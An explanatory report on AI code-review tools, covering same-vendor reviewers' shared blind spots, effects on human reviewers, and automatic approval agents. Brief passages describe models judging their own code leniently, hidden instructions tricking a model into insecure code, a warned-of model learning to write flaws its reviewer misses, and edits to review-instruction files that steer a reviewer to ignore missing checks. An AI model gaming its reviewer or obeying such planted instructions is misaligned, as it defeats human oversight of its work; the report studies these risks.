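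OpenAI acknowledges that the pull requests written by Codex differ from those written by people. People may give Codex smaller or more routine jobs than they do themselves, which should make the code easier to review. They may also care less about a change that took one sentence to request, and ignore good comments on it. Either could hide or exaggerate a real difference in how well the reviewer works on the two sets, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of similar changes.

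Even a matched comparison of action rates would miss the main danger, which is that the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots. Suppose two batches of code each contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer catches 60 in the first but only 30 in the second, because it shares the misunderstandings that caused the rest. If half its comments are correct in both cases, it posts 120 comments on the first batch and 60 on the second. If developers act on all the correct comments and no others, the action rate is 50% for both. Shared blind spots reduce the number of comments, which the action rate doesn't measure. The 36% would be more informative beside the equivalent figure for human-written pull requests, which OpenAI does not give.

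OpenAI's budget experiment does measure recall, and its result is less reassuring. The researchers collected serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and people had confirmed, then tested how many the newer reviewer could find with different amounts of computation. At every budget, it found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check.

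One possible explanation is that the writer and reviewer shared a misunderstanding. Another is that Codex had already removed its obvious mistakes while writing, leaving subtler ones. The test also included only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found, so it left out any that all of OpenAI's models overlook.

Bugs that surface after a merge would be better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer merged changes that later needed a fix, but they give no numbers and do not separate Codex's changes from people's. In her talk, Trębacz also warned that a model might learn to write code with problems its own reviewer misses. Comparing action rates is a poor test for that too, since missed problems attract no comments. The evidence shows that OpenAI's reviewer still finds real problems in Codex's work, which is a narrower conclusion than the one OpenAI draws. Nobody has shown how many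 more problems the reviewer would find in code from another source.

### Whether models go easy on their own code

Models judge their own work more leniently when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it, which is a common setup. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software projects and rate them from 0 to 10. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, a working patch outscored a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated them in its next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated a patch in a single reply. Ratings rose mostly for incorrect code. In another test, hidden instructions tricked the model into writing insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code when it rated it in the same conversation.

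Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more, so starting a new session should avoid most of the problem. A separate review tool normally does this anyway, unlike a developer who asks a coding agent "is this correct?" at the end of a long session.

CodeRabbit has used a similar finding to argue against reviewers from the company whose model wrote the code. Xu and Ye (2026), in *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, report that models fail to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time. That figure comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tested models largely on mathematics and found that they could correct the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the figure is an average over 14 open-source models without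 step-by-step reasoning. The result is a good reason to review code in a new session, but it gives only weak support for switching to another vendor's model.

Models also show little favouritism when they don't know who wrote the code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to short programming problems over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same solutions, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Most of the gap came from Claude's preference for code with documentation, which its own solutions usually had. After the researchers standardised the style, no significant preference remained. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution throughout. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model's preference for its own code can also be correct, if it writes better code than the other models.

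### Mistakes that models share

A fair reviewer can still miss the same errors as the writer. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on a function that swapped two aviation fuel requirements. International rules require jets to carry a final reserve of 30 minutes of fuel and piston aircraft 45 minutes. Claude passed the function in all five attempts and gave the swapped figures as the official rule. OpenAI's Codex also missed the error all five times, while Google's Gemini caught it every time.

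If Claude had written that function with the same wrong figures, another session of Claude would probably have approved it. Codex probably would have too, so using a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee that the error is caught. In a second function, all four of Zietsman's reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule on every attempt. But in an earlier experiment, Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Zietsman chose a handful of bugs to make the point, so these results show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

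Broader tests suggest that shared errors are common, at least outside code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Using a reviewer from a different company may therefore add less variety with today's best models than it did with weaker ones.

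### Reviews by another company's model

The cleanest way to separate a reviewer's skill from its independence is to have two models each write code and review both sets of drafts. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the draft or a corrected version. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests and the number of drafts each reviewer fixed or broke.

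| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) |

Claude was the better reviewer for both writers. If independence mattered most, each writer would have gained more from the other company's reviewer. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, so most of those failures were not permanent blind spots. Claude had only ten failed drafts, and each reviewer fixed three of them, but GPT-5.5 did worse on Claude's drafts because it also replaced working programs with faulty ones. A tool that only posts comments would do less damage, since someone could reject the bad advice.

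*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, in a fresh session, with reviews by GPT-5.4. Claude had written all 30 pieces of work, ten of which were code. Neither reviewer was significantly better overall, though Claude scored slightly higher on the code. But they found partly different errors. One review by each model caught 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%).

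That is a large gain for the same number of reviews, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been due to chance. The benefit may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. Claude had also planted the errors deliberately, as instructed, so the test doesn't show how well it would have caught mistakes it made by accident.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used accidental bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. An OpenAI model read each function eight times and flagged 30.0% of the faulty ones for blocking, along with 16.0% of a set of correct ones. A stronger Anthropic model flagged 3.6% of the faulty functions and 3.3% of the correct ones.

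This no longer looks like strong evidence for using another company's model when every objection is counted, including those the reviewer considered minor. By that count, the Anthropic model objected to 59.1% of the faulty functions and the OpenAI model to 34.5%, though the Anthropic model also objected to more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). The two models had different thresholds for calling a problem serious, and they ran with different settings.

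Dong also had Haiku review its own scientific code. With the clearer of two sets of instructions, Haiku flagged about 26% of its faulty programs, compared with 72.8% for the OpenAI model. But it also flagged fewer correct programs, 18.0% against 36.0%. Haiku is a small model and might do no better on code it didn't write.

Using different models had no advantage over using one model repeatedly in the test most like ordinary code review. Yang and colleagues merged three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol and caught 60.8% of the known bugs in public projects, up from 57.3% with a single review. Merging reviews by three different models from OpenAI and Anthropic caught 59.8%. Only the top five comments counted, so merging may have lost some bugs that only one model found.

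A reviewer that sees only the code and a vague request cannot catch some bugs. In Dong's study, models from three families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written requirements did not make clear what the function should do. As Zietsman argues, such cases need a precise specification or a test, and a reviewer from another company cannot supply the missing requirement.

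### Who sells independence

OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Cognition all sell both coding agents and reviewers, so they benefit if customers accept one supplier for both. According to ZenML's summary of Cognition's methods, a separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request written by Devin, Cognition's coding agent, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. These figures are a good reason to run the second agent, but they don't count the bugs that both agents miss.

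The best argument for using one model to write and review code is that it may be the strongest reviewer available. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a team that wrote with Claude and used a different model as the reviewer would have ended up with worse programs. A reviewer connected to the coding agent can also read the original request. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, GPT-5.4's combined score for precision and recall on code was 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it, although the study did not test whether the difference was due to chance. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest giving the reviewer the request but not the conversation in which the agent wrote the code.

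Companies that specialise in review make the opposite case. Xu and Ye published theirs the day after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. They note that Cursor's Bugbot uses the company's own Composer 2.5 by default, a model from the same family that writes code in Cursor. They compare this to an accountant auditing their own books. Qodo's *Why Your AI Coding Agent Shouldn't Review Its Own Code* makes a similar argument. Greptile says it has turned down repeated requests to add code generation.

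Using separate suppliers removes a conflict of interest, and some companies' security rules may require it, but it doesn't guarantee separate models. In *AI Code Review: Should the Author Be The Reviewer?* (2025), Greptile's Daksh Gupta acknowledged that Devin used the same language models as Greptile's reviewer, but argued that the reviewer still started fresh and followed different steps. That deals with the leniency Khullar and colleagues measured, but it wouldn't correct a wrong fuel rule in the shared model.

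CodeRabbit combines several models, and its own tests have included Anthropic's Opus 5 as well as OpenAI's models. Greptile built its reviewer on software from Anthropic. A team that writes code with Claude Code and buys reviews from another vendor may therefore still have Claude reviewing Claude's code, so it needs to ask the vendor which models it uses.

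## What happens to human reviewers

A human reviewer can still catch a bug that the coding agent and the review tool both missed, but only by reading the code. Whether AI review strengthens or weakens human review therefore depends both on whether the person and the tool together catch more bugs than the person used to catch alone, and on whether people still read and understand the code. A team can catch more bugs with the tool even while its reviewers read and understand less of the code.

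### Catching more bugs with less human effort

Suppose a tool catches a share *t* of the bugs in a set of pull requests, and a person catches a share *h*. If the two work independently, together they catch

`1 − (1 − t)(1 − h)`

because a bug gets through only when both miss it. Take 100 bugs, a tool that catches half of them and a person who would catch 60 alone. The tool finds 50, the person finds 60% of the other 50, and the total is 80.

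Now suppose the person starts skimming because the tool has already been through the code, and the person's catch rate halves to 0.3. The total is 65, which is still more than the 60 bugs the person used to find without the tool. The total stays above 60 as long as the person's rate stays above 0.2. In general, the break-even rate is

`(h − t) / (1 − t)`

A weaker tool leaves the reviewer much less room to slacken. If a reviewer working alone catches 60% of the bugs, then with a tool that catches 30%, the reviewer must still find about 43% of the bugs the tool misses to match the old total. With a tool that catches 60%, the total would match even if nobody read the code.

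The formula makes the combination look better than it is in two ways. First, it counts a bug as caught when the tool reports it, whether or not anyone fixes it. If authors fix only four in five of the real bugs that the 50% tool reports, its effective rate is 40%, and the break-even rate for the person rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Second, it assumes that people and models miss bugs independently, but they tend to miss some of the same ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 and the human reviewers had a combined catch rate of 82%, compared with the roughly 86% expected if their misses had been independent.

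A bigger difficulty is that a person's overall catch rate can hide how many of the tool's misses the person finds, which is the number that matters. Suppose the code has 100 bugs and the tool reports 50. The person confirms all 50, then finds five of the rest. The review lists 55 bugs, nearly as many as the 60 the person would have found alone. But the person has caught only 10% of what the tool missed, and the team is worse off than without the tool.

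### Company reports of more bugs caught

Two AI companies have published figures suggesting that the total has risen. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its review tool. Anthropic does not state whose comments it counted. The tool alone finds something in 31% of the company's pull requests under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000. Since 54% lies between those figures, the tool's comments could account for all of it, even if Anthropic's engineers had stopped commenting.

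The increase is still reasonable evidence that people or tools now point out more problems. But the figure counts pull requests with comments, not bugs, and it doesn't measure how closely people read the code before or after.

OpenAI's evidence is closer to what a team wants to know, since Trębacz and colleagues report a drop, of unspecified size, in merged changes that later needed a bug fix. But OpenAI's coding models also improved, and better code needs fewer fixes whoever reviews it. Many of its engineers also run the AI reviewer on their own code before opening a pull request. The tool's benefit to these engineers would appear in the figures even if human reviewers had become less careful. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk".

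### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In code review, anchoring would mean that people check the lines the tool flagged and neglect the rest. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted problems in small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. The developers then reviewed the programs in three conditions:

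- with no automated help;
- starting from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4;
- starting from a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic.

ChatGPT's reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as the developers who worked alone. If they had searched for the remaining problems as successfully as the unaided developers searched the whole program, they would have reported about 71%. Instead, they found roughly one in seven of the problems that ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is approximate because it mixes an average with a median, but the shortfall is large. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was in a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal, which used base 8 instead of base 16.

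The comments also suggest anchoring. Across all reviews, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's comments. The second group kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had reported, so their final reviews were longer and listed more problems. Most of the additions were minor. On a three-point severity scale, two outside developers gave ChatGPT's extra findings an average of 1.6 and the planted problems 2.2.

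The comments did not save time either. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for unaided reviews, although the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The developers were also no more confident in the result.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, with only 24 reviews in each condition, may have been too small to detect some real differences. The developers were also reviewing unfamiliar programs, and ChatGPT had received a one-sentence request for a detailed review. Current tools catch far more than ChatGPT did in the experiment. Anchoring does less harm when the tool is better, because there is less for the person to miss. The developers who received the complete review usually reported every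 planted problem. If a tool caught 70% of the bugs and a person found one in seven of the rest, the total would be about 74%, well above the 50% that people found alone in this experiment, although they would still have examined less of the code themselves.

OpenAI's contractors, too, were only about as thorough with CriticGPT's help as CriticGPT was by itself.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished, to protect the person's own search for problems. Developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish maker of software for connected vehicles, in which developers tried one tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew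 the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured preferences, so it does not contradict Tufano and colleagues, but together the two results suggest that the arrangement developers prefer may also narrow their search. It is also the usual arrangement, since most commercial tools comment within minutes of a pull request being opened.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read short files, parts of which were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but gave it the same scrutiny. The experiment did not test how people review code after an AI has commented on it. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue, their skills and their tendency to trust automation too much.

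### The same reviewers with three times the code

Outside the laboratory, human review has become thinner in several places, but the amount of code has also grown. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

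| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human commenting increased even though the percentage of pull requests receiving it fell. If the percentages start from the same point as the count of pull requests, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no recorded human review rose from 11 to about 99.

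The company's measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewer may have made up for the missing human reviews, as the formula allows. But these measures cannot detect bugs nobody has noticed, failures in production, or code that has become harder to maintain.

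The decline more likely came from reviewers having too many changes to get to, and from the company's decision to let some changes skip human review, than from complacency about AI-written code. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, the AI-written changes were just as likely to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, so reviewers seem to have taken them seriously when they got to them. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it cannot show what would have happened to human review if the volume had tripled without an AI reviewer.

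Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar decline in review comments in a broader analysis of open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. They counted the comments that people other than the author had left on particular lines of merged changes. In early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, they found about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to about 1.4 for changes with detectable signs of AI use (36% of the early 2024 level) and about 1.8 for the rest (46%).

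Growth in the amount of code could explain most of the apparent collapse in human attention. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. If people had kept writing the same number of comments, the number of comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of its old level. Each line would still have received less human attention, even if each reviewer put in as much effort as before.

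The share of changes that received any human review barely fell. For changes with no sign of AI use, it stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight points lower, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The clearest exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from under 5% to about 15%, while the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% by the end. Among projects active throughout the period, the rate was nearer 40%.

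A comment count is also a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to mention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would be expected to read, and the "no AI" group no doubt includes some AI-written changes that could not be identified as such. Most importantly, the figures pool projects that use AI review tools with projects that don't, so they cannot show whether the tools caused people to comment less or whether people would have commented even less without them.

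Agarwal and colleagues found that people working on public projects had become more willing to review agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual level for human-written ones. Part of this recovery may be less reassuring than it looks, because in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests the only person who examined the change was the developer who had requested it from the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

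Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get independent review more often than people's changes do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Evidence on the trend over time is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined the language of human comments on agent-written code and found no change over time in ordinary markers of a useful comment, but this result doesn't show whether reviewers had stopped writing some comments altogether.

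### Faster decisions

In the largest study of the change, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong and colleagues examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods: before it used any generative AI reviewer, while it used simpler language-model reviewers, and after an agentic reviewer first took part.

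In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, decision time fell from 8.5 days per thousand changed lines to about 6 in the agentic period. In projects that made little use of the simpler reviewers but took up agentic ones quickly, it fell from 10.4 days to about 5.9. The remaining projects had used the simpler reviewers on 91% of their pull requests, and their decisions did not become significantly faster.

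Measuring speed in days per line makes large changes look quick, and agentic reviewers in the projects that sped up tended to work on larger changes. The measure could therefore account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because in those projects, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were also less likely to take more than two days.

Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality, but they had no count of missed bugs. They judged quality by six warning signs, known as review smells, such as a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines, or more than three rounds of requested changes. In the two later periods, 69–76% of pull requests with only human reviewers had at least one smell, compared with 78–94% for most combinations that included an AI reviewer.

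Nearly all of the difference came from a smell called "Review Buddies", in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Among people, this may mean that too few colleagues know the code. A bot that reviews every pull request meets the definition automatically, whether its reviews are good or bad. Zhong and colleagues suggest that relying on one AI reviewer narrows the range of feedback. This is plausible because a model can consistently miss the same error, but their data do not test it.

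Another smell, lack of review, applies to a pull request only if no person or AI reviewer other than the author took part. A change that only a bot had read would therefore not be counted, so this measure can miss a shift from human to AI review, which matters most here. The study's best evidence about human attention comes from the review conversations. In 75–95% of the reviews that agents started or that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

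A person can approve a good change this way and save an hour. But the reply suggests the person relied partly on the agent's account of the bug, and the records would look the same if that account had been wrong. The results are also correlations. Projects chose when to adopt AI reviewers and which changes to use them on, and many other things about software development changed between 2022 and 2026.

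Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, came closer to isolating the effect of a tool by comparing 689 maintainers who started using GitHub Copilot's reviewer at different times with 1,902 who did not use it. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. The extra comments may be Copilot's own. At any given moment, human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged than those it had not. Among pull requests from automated accounts, mostly simple bots that do routine updates, those Copilot had reviewed were about 21% less likely to be merged.

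Copilot may have made each human contribution slightly quicker to deal with while increasing the number of contributions. Xu and colleagues suggest that fast, reliable feedback encourages people to submit more. But the number of human-written pull requests rose only briefly, peaking in the first month and then falling below the comparison group's level, while the increase from bots continued. Human-written changes also had about 14% fewer added lines on average, which alone could have made them faster to merge. Maintainers chose whether to use Copilot, and those who expected a busy period had more reason to do so. The study did not measure how many bugs got through.

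### Knowledge that bug counts leave out

Code review also spread knowledge of the code, so even a complete count of the bugs would miss much of its purpose. AI reviewers have a narrower focus. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations and found that more than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also asked questions to understand a change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

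Reviewers learn how a program works by reading its code. To decide whether a retry loop is safe, a reviewer has to learn how the server behaves, which other parts of the program depend on it and why somebody chose the waiting time between retries. A reviewer who reads only the tool's comment about a missing limit can confirm the bug and request the fix without learning any of this. Either way the review catches the same bug, but the missing knowledge matters months later, when the server changes and somebody has to work out what will break.

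Many developers describe this loss in the articles and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." From such accounts, the researchers built a theory in which shallow reviews lead to what developers call comprehension debt, a growing body of code that works but that nobody on the team understands. Reviewers then know less about the surrounding code, which makes the next review harder and likely to be shallower as well.

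Junior developers may lose the most. They used to learn from a senior colleague's comments on their code and from reading other people's changes. Another developer in the same collection warned that "juniors who skip the 'read the diff carefully' step never build the mental model". If fewer juniors learn to read code critically, a company will later have fewer people who can check what its tools produce, and this won't show up in bug counts for years.

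The tools' defenders reasonably reply, as these accounts also do in places, that if software handles the routine checks, an experienced reviewer has more time to discuss the design of a change, which is what a junior can least easily learn elsewhere. A clear explanation of a bug can also teach its reader something, whether a person or a tool wrote it. However, Agarwal and colleagues' theory suggests that a conscientious reviewer who thinks hard about what a change is for, but no longer follows how the code does it, can lose track of the details. The theory organises what developers believe, and the researchers present it as claims for others to test.

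There is better evidence that AI can interfere with learning when people write code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin tested writing code with an assistant, so their result applies to reviewing only by analogy. The analogy seems fair when a junior developer accepts a tool's conclusion instead of working through the code.

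Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly in companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

In one invented example, a team has built a program that runs experiments, scores the results and automatically promotes the best one. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, all the tests pass and every pull request has been reviewed. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any experiment that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment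 could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has.

Counting reviews or comments would not have exposed that gap, and a test would have caught it only if somebody had thought to write one for experiments that stop early. Auditors could discover that such gaps were common by examining a sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to prepare better if they may have to explain their work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading scheme needs testing in practice.

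## Tools that approve changes without a human reviewer

A review tool that only comments leaves the decision to merge to a person, but if a project requires just one approval, a tool that can give it can settle that decision. Projects require the approval so that nobody can add code alone.

Developers could get round that rule before AI tools could approve changes. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, runs scripts that a project's developers write. Such a script could approve a pull request, so a developer could satisfy the rule alone and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. In 2022 GitHub let organisations turn these approvals off, but left them on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

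The approval tools of 2026 again let software satisfy the rule, this time as an advertised feature. A language model examines the change, and the team limits what the model may approve.

### The change in 2026

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March, it left approval to people. By late June, Cursor had documented Approval Agents, which approve pull requests that meet a team's criteria and can assign human reviewers to the rest. In September, Copilot became able to approve pull requests too. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready. Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the required number of approvals only if an administrator turns the feature on, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths.

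Anthropic followed on 23 November with the beta of Claude Ship, which combines the existing Code Review with two new agents (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). PR Steward fixes failing tests, merge conflicts and the problems reviewers find, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies the team's approval policy and approves the change itself where the policy allows.

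Some companies have built their own systems. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that a system at Meta had merged more than 331,000 changes by May. AI fully approves 19.2% of Intercom's pull requests, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

### One policy and two pull requests

A team writes its policy for Claude Approvals in a file called `.claude/approvals.yml`. A short one might look like this:

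```
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve documentation."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 0 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Login code needs two people."
    paths: ["src/login/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

In each rule, `paths` lists the files the rule covers, and `seats` is the number of people who must approve. The `claude` setting controls whether Claude may approve or only comment.

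Suppose a bot opens a pull request that corrects a sentence in the documentation. Once the team enforces the policy, Claude can approve the change, and the policy doesn't require a human reviewer. If GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's can count, so the correction can merge before any person has looked at it.

Anthropic published a more cautious example, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. A customer had misunderstood a page about which usage data a certain access key could retrieve. A product manager asked Claude whether a fix was under way, and Claude opened a pull request. Code Review found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening.

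Suppose a developer changes how long users stay logged in. The second rule applies, so Claude cannot approve the change and two people must. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool, notes that one of them can be the author, so a two-person rule may guarantee only one other reader, and a one-person rule may guarantee none. *Claude Ship*, Anthropic's product page, says that teams can choose whether the author counts as an approver.

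If one pull request changes both the documentation and the login code, the stricter rule governs all of it. Cursor's agents instead look for a file called `APPROVAL_POLICY.md` in each changed file's folder and the folders above it, and the closest one takes priority. A folder can therefore have looser rules than the project as a whole, which is convenient for documentation but means that a strict policy at the top of a project does not protect every folder below it.

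File paths are only a rough guide to a change's risk. For example, the length of a login session might be set in a general settings file that the policy above does not mention. A team can cover such cases with a classifier, which is a plain-language question that a model answers about each change, such as "Could this affect who can log in?" A rule can depend on the answer and on facts such as the number of changed lines or who opened the pull request.

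*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026), an engineer's critique of the product, recommends letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. A classifier that wrongly removes a reviewer may let a dangerous change through unread, whereas a mistake by one that can only add reviewers wastes somebody's time or leaves the ordinary rule in force.

The `advisory` line keeps Anthropic's automatic code reviews running, but approval doesn't depend on their results unless the team adds a condition. Without that condition, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. The policy also has no access to automated test results, so the team has to make those a separate requirement on GitHub.

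The example is in observe mode, in which Claude posts the decision it would have made but approves nothing. Anthropic recommends starting this way. The mode still has side effects, as ryanvale (2026) warns in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* ("observe mode does not mean zero side effects"). The check usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass. Once the policy covers every file in a pull request, automatic Code Review normally stops unless a matching rule specifies it. A team that left out the `advisory` line could therefore lose reviews it already had, even though it meant only to observe.

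An approval has to expire when the code changes. Otherwise an author could get a spelling correction approved and then add new login code to the same pull request. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when new commits arrive, and someone can then ask Copilot to review again. Cursor's agents can rerun after every push.

### Changing the rules of approval

A pull request's author might also try to loosen the policy in that same pull request. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the project's main branch, and Cursor's agents use the earlier version where they can and otherwise leave the decision to a person. Both prevent a change from loosening its own rules, but once a policy change merges, it affects every later pull request.

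Mawer mainly objects that Anthropic's permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. An edit to the review instructions may look as harmless as a documentation fix, but if it tells the reviewer to ignore missing permission checks, a later change to the login code that lacks them may get a clean review. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a software team's account of its own system, describes a simple precaution. The team classes the files that define high risk as high-risk themselves, so a person has to approve any change to them.

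A change's author may also be able to clear the objections to it. The review tool cubic normally withholds approval while any of its findings remain open, but the author, or a coding agent working on the pull request, can dispute a finding by replying that it is wrong. Under cubic's default policy, a separate agent checks the reply against the code. Under its most permissive setting, resolving the last discussion is enough to get the change approved, if no other rule blocks it.

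### A clean review as grounds for approval

Review tools withhold doubtful findings because developers stop reading the comments when too many are false alarms. If a review with no findings can lead to automatic approval, withholding a doubtful finding that is correct could allow a defect to be merged without a person reviewing it.

In an example with invented error rates, two AI reviewers each read 100 pull requests, ten of which contain a bug. The first is tuned for developers and flags half of the faulty pull requests and 2% of the sound ones, leaving about 93 unflagged, five of them faulty. The second is over-sensitive and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones, leaving 64 unflagged, one of them faulty.

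False warnings would annoy developers as comments, but they do little harm when a tool is deciding whether to approve a change, because they only send 27 sound pull requests to people who would have had to review them anyway. A team should therefore set a stricter standard for approving a change than for posting no comments on it. Findings that cubic drops after reaching its comment limit never block approval.

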